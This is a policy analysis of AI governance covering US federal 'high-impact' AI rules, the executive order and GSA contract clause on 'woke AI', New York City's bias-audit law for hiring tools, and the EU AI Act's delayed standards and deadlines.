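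Some agencies met the deadline by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for both of its deployed high-impact uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. Energy's decision is more defensible than its timing suggests. Its two uses were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building custom versions of it, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A general office assistant doesn't fit the definition of high-impact well, so the original label was probably the mistake.

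Waivers were rare. FedScoop described only one in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that finds lessons learned in past documents. The chief AI officer had waived the tool's independent review, but the Department of Energy had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it needed no waiver.

In late 2023, commenters on the draft of M-24-10 worried that chief AI officers would have too much freedom to grant waivers, and OMB responded in the final version by requiring annual certification and a public summary. M-25-21 kept both requirements. But agencies made 110 determinations and granted hardly any waivers, so the strongest checks apply to the way of avoiding safeguards that they rarely use. Determinations also require a public summary, but many of the reasons agencies gave do little more than restate the "principal basis" test.

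### The case for leaving it to agencies

OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), the office's reply to those comments, explains why it rejected an exhaustive list of risky uses. The government has too many missions for such a list to be complete, and AI changes too quickly for it to stay accurate. OMB also argued that risk depends on context, so the same kind of tool can be harmless in one agency and dangerous in another. A program that summarises text, for example, needs very different testing for press cuttings than for asylum interviews.

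Friedler and Selbst add a practical reason. By the 2024 count, agencies were using AI for more than two thousand purposes, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' suicide risk. OMB has one small technology office for all of them, and its staff are unlikely to know much about either of these subjects. Agency staff are better placed to judge whether a clinical tool is safe. The practices mostly concern procedure because OMB can check more easily whether an impact assessment exists than whether the system works.

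Some evidence supports this argument. Most labels stayed the same when the rules changed, and Energy used judgment that a fixed list would have prevented when it corrected its Copilot label. Overusing the label also means that staff spend time on an impact assessment for an office assistant that they could spend testing the fraud model.

The argument for letting agencies decide is weaker for tools that many of them share. OMB's deputy director for management told a conference in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop. By Kaplow's reasoning about rules and standards, OMB should have decided once whether an office chatbot is high-impact. It could do this for common tools and still let agencies decide about specialized ones, such as the Department of the Interior's bullfrog system.

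Canada's government uses a different method, which Friedler and Selbst describe but do not favor. An agency answers questions about a proposed system, such as how high the stakes are and how easily someone could reverse a decision. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four tiers, and higher tiers require stricter safeguards and more senior approval. The government publishes the results. A fraud-scoring system would fall into one of these tiers, so officials would not have to make a single all-or-nothing choice. But the agency still answers the questions about its own system, and it can lower the total by adding safeguards, so a good score on one risk can offset a bad score on another.

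### Fewer people to do the overseeing

The case for agency judgment depends on agencies having staff to exercise it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a Washington conference in October that keeping a person involved in AI tasks was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. Rojas wanted to let the tools do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a strong risk management framework. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop at the same event.

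Rojas was talking about AI tools in general, not high-impact systems, and he did not propose ignoring M-25-21. He might not have to, because the memorandum requires "suitable" human oversight but does not require a person to approve each output. Its provisions on training, independent review and appeals would be harder to meet without staff.

Staff cuts also affect which systems count as high-impact. In the invented example, the second official's answer depended on investigators checking each flagged claim before anyone lost a payment. If the agency later cut its investigators from 50 to 10, each would have five times as many files, and some would probably start accepting the score without much checking. The score would then be a principal basis for stopping payments. M-24-10 would have required the chief AI officer to reassess the determination after such a significant change. M-25-21 allows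 a reassessment but doesn't require one, so the old label could stay in the inventory.

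## The order against "woke AI" and how it became a contract clause

OMB's "high-impact" safeguards cover how agencies use AI, while a separate directive, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, covers which AI they may buy. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agency heads to buy large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) only if they are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. "Woke" is a mostly hostile term for progressive views on race and gender. Fourteen months later, after two public drafts, vendors got a contract clause with a weakened duty to be accurate and hardly any duty to be neutral.

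### Two principles and no test

The order calls its two requirements the Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

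The order is fairly specific about what officials must do. It gave OMB 120 days to write guidance and agencies another 90 to adopt procedures. It is vague about how anyone would tell whether a model passes:

- **Measured how?** The order names no test or benchmark.
- **Over which outputs?** A model gives different answers depending on the wording of the question and on the hidden instructions that an operator adds.
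- **By whom?** Every agency head has to buy only models that comply, so two of them could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.
- **With what tolerance?** Every LLM gets some facts wrong, so "shall be truthful" would rule out all of them if an agency read it literally.

The gaps in the order matter even to an agency that wants to obey it. In a hypothetical test, evaluators ask a model to argue for a tax cut 100 times and against it 100 times. It refuses 4 of the requests in favor and 9 of the requests against. That difference could easily be chance, but it almost certainly wouldn't be if the refusal rates were the same with 1,000 requests on each side. The evaluators would then know that the model treats the two positions differently, but they couldn't tell from the order whether a difference of five percentage points is a breach. They also wouldn't know whether the developers intended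 it, and the order forbids only judgments that developers encode "intentionally".

Two of the order's three complaints about existing products involve image generators, one of which changed the race or sex of historical figures. But the order defines an LLM as a model that produces "natural-language responses", so it doesn't clearly cover images.

The exception for visible judgments is odd too. According to Government Executive's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025), xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments that month, after an update instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing such instructions. A developer that published a slanted instruction could argue that it met that principle, though the model might still fail on truthfulness.

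### OMB asks for documents

OMB's guidance was due on 20 November 2025 and came out on 11 December, three weeks late. A government shutdown that autumn may explain the delay. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, answers the question of proof with paperwork. When an agency wants to buy an LLM, it must ask the vendor for at least four things:

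- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product
- user resources such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox will do

Large vendors publish most of this anyway. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for more, such as the results of bias tests that compare a model's answers to paired political prompts. OMB deliberately set no score that a model has to reach, because the order had told it to "avoid over-prescription". Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts.

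OMB also softened the principles slightly. Its restatement of neutrality mentions "ideological dogmas" but omits "such as DEI". It acknowledged that neutrality matters less for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the director extends it, while the order has no expiry date.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a process for reporting biased outputs. OMB did not require them to publish or submit the updates, so anyone checking whether an agency met the deadline would have to ask that agency. Lawrence and colleagues had the same problem with the directives of 2019 and 2020.

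### GSA writes the terms

On the day of the order, no one had yet written the contract language. A senior White House official told reporters that DEI was the order's "main" focus and that the administration expected GSA, the government's purchasing agency, to draft the language.

*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA's first draft, came out in March 2026. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the principles, which is weaker than the order's "shall". It was harsher in other respects, because it named diversity, equity and inclusion again after OMB had left them out, and it dropped the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can see. Read literally, the draft meant that a vendor could violate its terms if a chatbot wrote a partisan speech on request.

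The draft also let the government run automated tests on a system at any time, using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to show the vendor. A vendor could therefore lose a contract for failing a test it had never seen. The draft left out the order's "reasonable period to cure", which vendors were supposed to get before they had to pay for removing a failed system.

Companies objected, and GSA published a second version on 17 June. The new version restored written notice and time to fix problems, and capped what a vendor could owe for decommissioning, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. More than 75 comments followed. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), the trade group ACT asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks and clarify the principles. The Business Software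 Alliance, another trade group, wanted widely available tests instead of secret ones, and a duty limited to "commercially reasonable efforts".

The most critical comments questioned whether vendors could comply at all. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that a coalition of contractors told GSA that a firm which only resells or hosts someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, whose platform offers other companies' models, called it irrational to hold such a firm responsible for those models. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make one for the whole government.

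GSA issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own purchasing regulation. It took full effect on 19 October, and GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of comments. The final text no longer includes the ban on partisan judgments. The new duty is to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to answer factual questions accurately (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

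| | What the order said | What a vendor must do under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model "shall be truthful" | Use reasonable efforts to make it accurate and objective and to have it admit uncertainty |
| Neutrality | No manipulating answers for "ideological dogmas", no hidden partisan judgments | No direct duty, but supply documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request |
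| Testing | Nothing | Accept automated government tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Changes to the model | Nothing | Report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs worse |
| Failure | Pay decommissioning costs if the agency ends the contract, after time to cure | Pay them up to 25% of the affected order, and accept suspension "at any time" |
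| Government data | Nothing | Protect it, and hold any subcontractor that handles it to the clause |

The neutrality row is somewhat inconsistent. The clause still refers to the principles but no longer lists them, so a vendor has to look them up in the order or in M-26-04. The order also still requires agencies to include terms on both principles in every LLM contract. A vendor could satisfy GSA's clause, and the agency buying its product would still have to decide whether the product was neutral.

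### Terms the order never mentioned

Most of the clause has little to do with ideology. Even in the nine-page March draft, the two principles took up about a dozen lines. The rest covered who owns the government's data, a ban on training models with it, reporting of security incidents and a ban on foreign AI. Some of this came from outside the order, such as the definition of American systems, for which the draft cites OMB's 2025 memorandum on buying AI.

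One of the extra terms conflicted with the safety rules that AI companies set for themselves. The March draft gave the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, whether the refusal reflected a political slant or a safety measure. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft just after the government's public break with Anthropic, which followed a dispute over which uses the company would permit. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told MeriTalk that the proposed policies would be "an overall detriment to advancing key safeguards in AI systems".

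The phrase "Unbiased AI Principles" also came to cover more than it did in the order. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) shows that the June draft put its criteria on foreign control under that heading. Foreign control of a model may matter a great deal for security, but it isn't a measure of neutrality in the order's sense.

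The final clause is narrower in most ways. It doesn't apply to AI that contractors use only internally. It does cover chatbots, agents, and ordinary office software in which an LLM is a material feature, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), another law firm's alert. The June draft had excluded LLMs inside common commercial products, an exemption that also weakened the first AI inventories.

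### Relief, worry and the free-speech objection

The relief was mostly about what GSA removed. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the near-disappearance of the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She saw the changes as a sign of how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Anex-Ries, who had been very critical in the spring, now called the text a significant improvement.

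Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. McSherry feared that officials could label a view ideological and then refuse to work with a company because of it. Anex-Ries saw a little room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than in the earlier drafts.

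Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, raised a similar objection the week of the order. He told Government Executive that the ambiguity "pulls all the power to decide what's acceptable into the administration". A company that wants federal business but doesn't know what is acceptable will train its model to stay well away from whatever the current officials dislike.

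The order's defence is that the government is acting only as a customer. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how privately sold AI models work, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. The argument has limits, but it is a good one. An agency can refuse a chatbot that invents history, just as it can refuse a faulty truck, and no company has a right to a federal contract.

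The government's case is weaker if the condition reaches what a company offers everyone else. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal AIDS money adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition governed their speech outside the funded programme. A vendor would be in a similar position if it had to retrain the model it sells to the public, rather than write separate instructions for government users. That comparison depends on a court treating a model's outputs as the company's speech, which isn't settled. M-26-04 helps the government by counting customisable instructions among the controls a vendor can point to, but the clause's "design, train, and configure" leaves open whether retraining could be required. President Trump was less careful to separate government products from public ones. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke"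 AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes his appeal to "all American companies" to join in rejecting "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

It is still unclear whether any agency has refused or ended a contract because a model failed the principles. Neither the order nor M-26-04 requires agencies to publish such a decision. The break with Anthropic isn't an example, since it was over permitted uses. The clause has been in full effect only since October, and GSA didn't plan to add it to its main catalogue of contracts until 6 November.

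### Who made the policy

The president chose the subject and the two principles. OMB turned them into a request for documents, and GSA turned them into a duty to make an effort. Companies and advocates seem to have shaped that last step more than the White House did. Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the data, and the final clause puts them on subcontractors that handle government data. Tillipman proposed a test for which records about government use of AI need protection, and GSA adopted a very similar one. Matland expected organised coalitions to decide the outcome when a policy is both vague and contested, and the 75 comments from firms with good lawyers seem to fit that prediction.

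GSA kept the government's right to test for bias, truthfulness, safety, ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". The government can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. The officials who write the tests will therefore settle most of what the order left open, including the tolerance. Because the clause no longer names DEI or any other ideology, a later administration with opposite politics could use the same words against different answers.

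## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

New York City's law on hiring software specifies exactly how to measure bias, whereas the order on "woke AI" gave agencies no way to measure neutrality. Few employers have visibly followed the city's law. Unlike the federal directives, it binds private employers directly, and a city agency is responsible for enforcing it.

### A ratio, a web page and a notice

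The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect without the mayor's signature. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people, if an employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit no more than a year before using the tool
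- post a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool
- notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days beforehand, and list the characteristics the tool assesses

The law left most of the content of a bias audit open. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency in charge of enforcement, settled it in rules that it issued in April 2023 after two rounds of public comment. Enforcement began that July. The central calculation is the impact ratio:

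**Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group**

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. Their selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80. The auditor repeats this calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination, such as Black women.

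Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. One of the department's worked examples is a "culture fit" tool that scores 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, for a ratio of 0.33. The groups in the example are tiny, but an employer with the same result for thousands of people would comply by posting it.

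The formula can also miss bias in how employers use a tool. When a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer applies. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so both ratios are 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the women's ratio at the real cut-off is 0.25, which the audit wouldn't show.

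The audit required by Local Law 144 also covers only race, ethnicity and sex. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case over biased hiring software, against a company whose system automatically rejected older applicants. The city's audit would not have tested for age bias.

### How an employer ends up outside the law

The department's rules narrowed the phrase "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

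Here is how the second situation works for three invented employers that use the same software and combine its score with other criteria.

| Employer | Software score | Interview | Work sample | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| B | 33% | 34% | 33% | No |
| C | 50% | 50% | Not used | No, because a tie isn't "more" |

The law would cover Employer B if it used the score alone to decide whom to interview, because the rules count early screening even when a person makes the final decision. If every applicant gets an interview, B does not have to do an audit, post anything or give notice.

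The test is harder to apply than it looks because recruiters rarely write down percentages, and applicants can't see them anyway. A New York employer that decides its tool is outside Local Law 144 doesn't have to record the decision or tell anyone, whereas a federal agency that decides a listed system isn't high-impact is supposed to publish a summary of its reasons.

The rules also weakened the notice. The law lets applicants ask for "an alternative selection process or accommodation", but the rules don't require employers to offer an alternative. Employers can also post the notice in the jobs section of their website, where applicants may never see it.

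### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators at Cornell University look for the audits and notices in autumn 2023. The students searched as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

| Employers | Checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
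| Without | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The notice count is a minimum because the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email or post, which the rules allow. The audit count may overstate how common it is for employers to post audits, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included companies they already knew had posted one. Most of the other companies on the list hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

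Wright and colleagues don't conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law, because an employer may have no audit on its website for several reasons. It may not use a hiring tool at all, or it may use one and have decided, correctly or not, that the law doesn't cover it. It may never have heard of the law, or it may be hiding an audit. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but can't identify the ones that don't, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." The searchers who checked the early federal directives had a similar problem with the 26 tasks they marked unclear.

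When Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, which is a legitimate way to comply. Even a posted audit could be ambiguous, since one employer published its audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

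Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. A company that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 complies with the city's law but gives a plaintiff's lawyer useful evidence under federal law. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told interviewers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line.

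The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. That would worry many employers if they expected to pay it, but if the odds of being caught were one in a hundred (an invented figure), the expected cost would be about $5,500, far less than a discrimination suit could cost.

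### Waiting for complaints

Employers that broke the law were unlikely to be caught because the department mostly waited for complaints. Applicants can complain only after learning that a tool scored them, and an employer that ignores the law won't have sent the required notice.

The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller's staff called the system "ineffective". Three quarters of their test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer.

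The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, and Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they gain if employers expect a crackdown. Still, a gap of 17 to one is hard to explain by differences of judgment. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office on these reviews.

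The department took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) listing employers that had posted audits. It therefore reviewed employers that had at least tried to comply and did not review those that had posted nothing.

Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said there had been few complaints.

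Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no proactive powers to investigate, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that it may enforce proactively. The text better supports the Comptroller's reading, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation without requiring a complaint. But it doesn't give the department any specific right to inspect an employer's software or records, which may be what Wright and colleagues had in mind.

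After the Comptroller's review, the department accepted 10 of 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the complaint process, train staff and review bias audits more carefully. Citing limited resources, it refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to study why complaints were so rare. It also said, correctly, that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the law's design leaves little way for such evidence to emerge.

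The Council and the department specified the audit calculation precisely, including a rule that lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. But employers decided who had to do the calculation, almost nobody checked, and the likely penalty was close to zero. A more detailed formula would not have changed any of that.

### A new commissioner in 2026

The department's leadership has since changed. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the first ten months under Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it now has a research and analytics division. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but most of its warnings concern pricing, subscriptions and fees. Law firms also have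 an interest in predicting tougher enforcement.

The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's approach to AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), the Council also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. It isn't clear whether the department has fined anyone under Local Law 144.

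The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has shown that it can act without waiting for complaints. In February it inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them, according to its *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). That campaign was about predatory treatment of job seekers, not bias audits, but Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, and Wright and colleagues found no audits from any of them. The department could send the same firms another letter asking whether they use hiring software.

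Illinois, by contrast, amended its human rights law to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and to require notice, with effect from January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The wording is closer to a standard than to a rule, but it forbids the harm itself. An employer in New York can meet every requirement of Local Law 144 while using a tool with a very poor impact ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

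### The first public audits

In the law's defense, no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial hiring software, and by November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 public reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable to the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a few low ones can affect a large share of audits. The later collection was also larger.

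Some employers published audit results that a cautious lawyer would have advised them to withhold. Researchers can now compare tools and auditors, and lawmakers elsewhere can see the problems that arise when companies must report on themselves.

Some audits used made-up applicants because there wasn't enough real data, and in at least one case the auditor assigned scores with a random number generator, so the result didn't measure the hiring tool. The law requires employers to publish the date they first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it in 86% of the audits. The formula divides a group's rate by the highest rate, so the ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of audits had a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

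Missing data is a bigger problem, and 83% of the audits reported some. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the less extreme assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

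The law was meant to help job seekers, but they benefited least from it. The Cornell students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding the documents, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the enforcing agency in a standard format, and that the agency publish them all in one place. That would help with the audits that exist. For employers that post no audit, the city could borrow from the AI in Government Act, which required federal agencies without AI to post a statement saying so. If employers had to file a line explaining why they consider themselves outside Local Law 144, Wright and colleagues could have learned which of the 373 employers with no posted audit believed the law didn't apply to them, and why.

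## The EU AI Act and the bodies that fill in its requirements

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the filing duty that New York's hiring law lacks. Software for sorting job applications is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which normally makes it "high-risk". A company can decide that its product poses no significant risk, but it must then write down why and register the product in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the database entry but kept the filing duty.

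The Act is much vaguer about what a high-risk product has to achieve, requiring, for example, an "appropriate level" of accuracy. Legislators left the details to private standards bodies. For the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, they left the details to a code that outside experts would draft. The experts finished the code in less than ten months. The standards bodies got their instructions in May 2023, but by October 2026 companies could rely on only one of their standards.

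### From article to standard

EU product law has divided the work this way since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements" and technical bodies write the rest. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the route in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the standards bodies. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards institutes.
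2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. Commission officials attend as observers and can't vote.
3. Outsiders can comment on the draft during a public enquiry.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished text covers the law and the request.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A standard has no legal effect until the last step, which creates a "presumption of conformity". A company that follows the standard then counts as meeting the matching article of the Act, unless an authority can show otherwise. Nobody has to use the standard, but a company that doesn't must justify its own method.

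The Commission checks standards against a list of criteria it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, use reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. These criteria are hard to meet together when the law uses a word like "appropriate", because setting any pass mark means interpreting that word.

### What "appropriate" accuracy amounts to

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider (the company that develops the system) must declare the accuracy level and metric in the instructions for use.

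Suppose a company sells software that sorts CVs, and tests it on 1,000 applicants, of whom experienced recruiters consider 100 qualified. The software shortlists 150 people, and 80 of them are among the qualified. The numbers are invented, but the company could honestly report any of these:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants sorted correctly | (80 + 830) ÷ 1,000 | 91% |
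| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Share of the shortlist who are qualified | 80 ÷ 150 | 53% |

The 91% accuracy is barely informative, since a program that rejected everyone would classify 90% of these applicants correctly. But Article 15 doesn't specify which metric to declare or set a minimum for any metric.

The Act's preamble is slightly more specific. *Recital 74*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties the expected level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If rival products find 90 of the 100 qualified applicants, a system that finds 80 might fall short. Somebody would have to run the rival products on the same applicants to establish that, but the Act only tells the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks.

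*Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns that article of the Act into yes-or-no checks. Two of them are whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented, and whether reports of robustness tests are complete and on record. Our CV company could answer yes to both with any of its three figures, or with much worse ones. It ends up with a number and a metric it chose itself, backed by a file of test reports.

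A harmonised standard should narrow this, but CEN and CENELEC haven't finished the one for accuracy. It will probably specify how to measure and report accuracy, as New York's formula does for bias, and let each provider choose the level, because a single threshold would be unlikely to suit CV sorting, exam marking and credit scoring.

Nobody outside the company has to check the figure before the software goes on sale. Among the uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. A national authority could review the CV software later and decide that missing 20 of every 100 qualified people isn't "appropriate". The company would then learn how the authority interprets the word, and could contest the decision in court.

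### Missed dates

Almost everything that was supposed to give the high-risk rules their content has been late.

| What was due | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, first request | April 2025 | Missed |
| Standards, revised request | August 2025 | Missed, with the first standard taking legal effect on 14 October 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 |
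| Duties for systems on the Act's list of uses | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

The first request went out more than a year before the Act was final, so JTC 21 began work on standards for a law whose text was still changing. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together. These are early-stage problems, but the revised request of June 2025 allowed only two more months.

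An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023. The Commission considered whether it could satisfy the Act's article on quality management, but decided against using it because "risk" means different things in the two texts. ISO's management standards mainly cover risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers risks of harm to other people. The Commission seems right about this, though using the existing standard would have saved time.

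JTC 21 wrote its own version instead, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October. The standard covers how a provider sets up and maintains its quality management, so our CV company could now follow an official text on its internal procedures, but it would still have none on accuracy. The other standards were still in development as of October 2026, according to *AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

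The Commission, not the standards bodies, is responsible for the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the Commission missed a February deadline for them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer practical examples, but they are only the Commission's interpretation of the law, which the EU's Court of Justice can overrule. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, predicts that national authorities will still start from the guidelines, so a company that departs from them will need good written reasons. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

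### The Digital Omnibus

By late 2025 the high-risk duties were nine months away and companies had no standards to follow. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, 2025). Under this initial proposal, the countdown to the duties would start only once the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and the duties would apply to the listed uses by December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred fixed dates.

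Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council agreed on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. In the amendment's preamble, Parliament and the Council blame late standards, late guidance, and member states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

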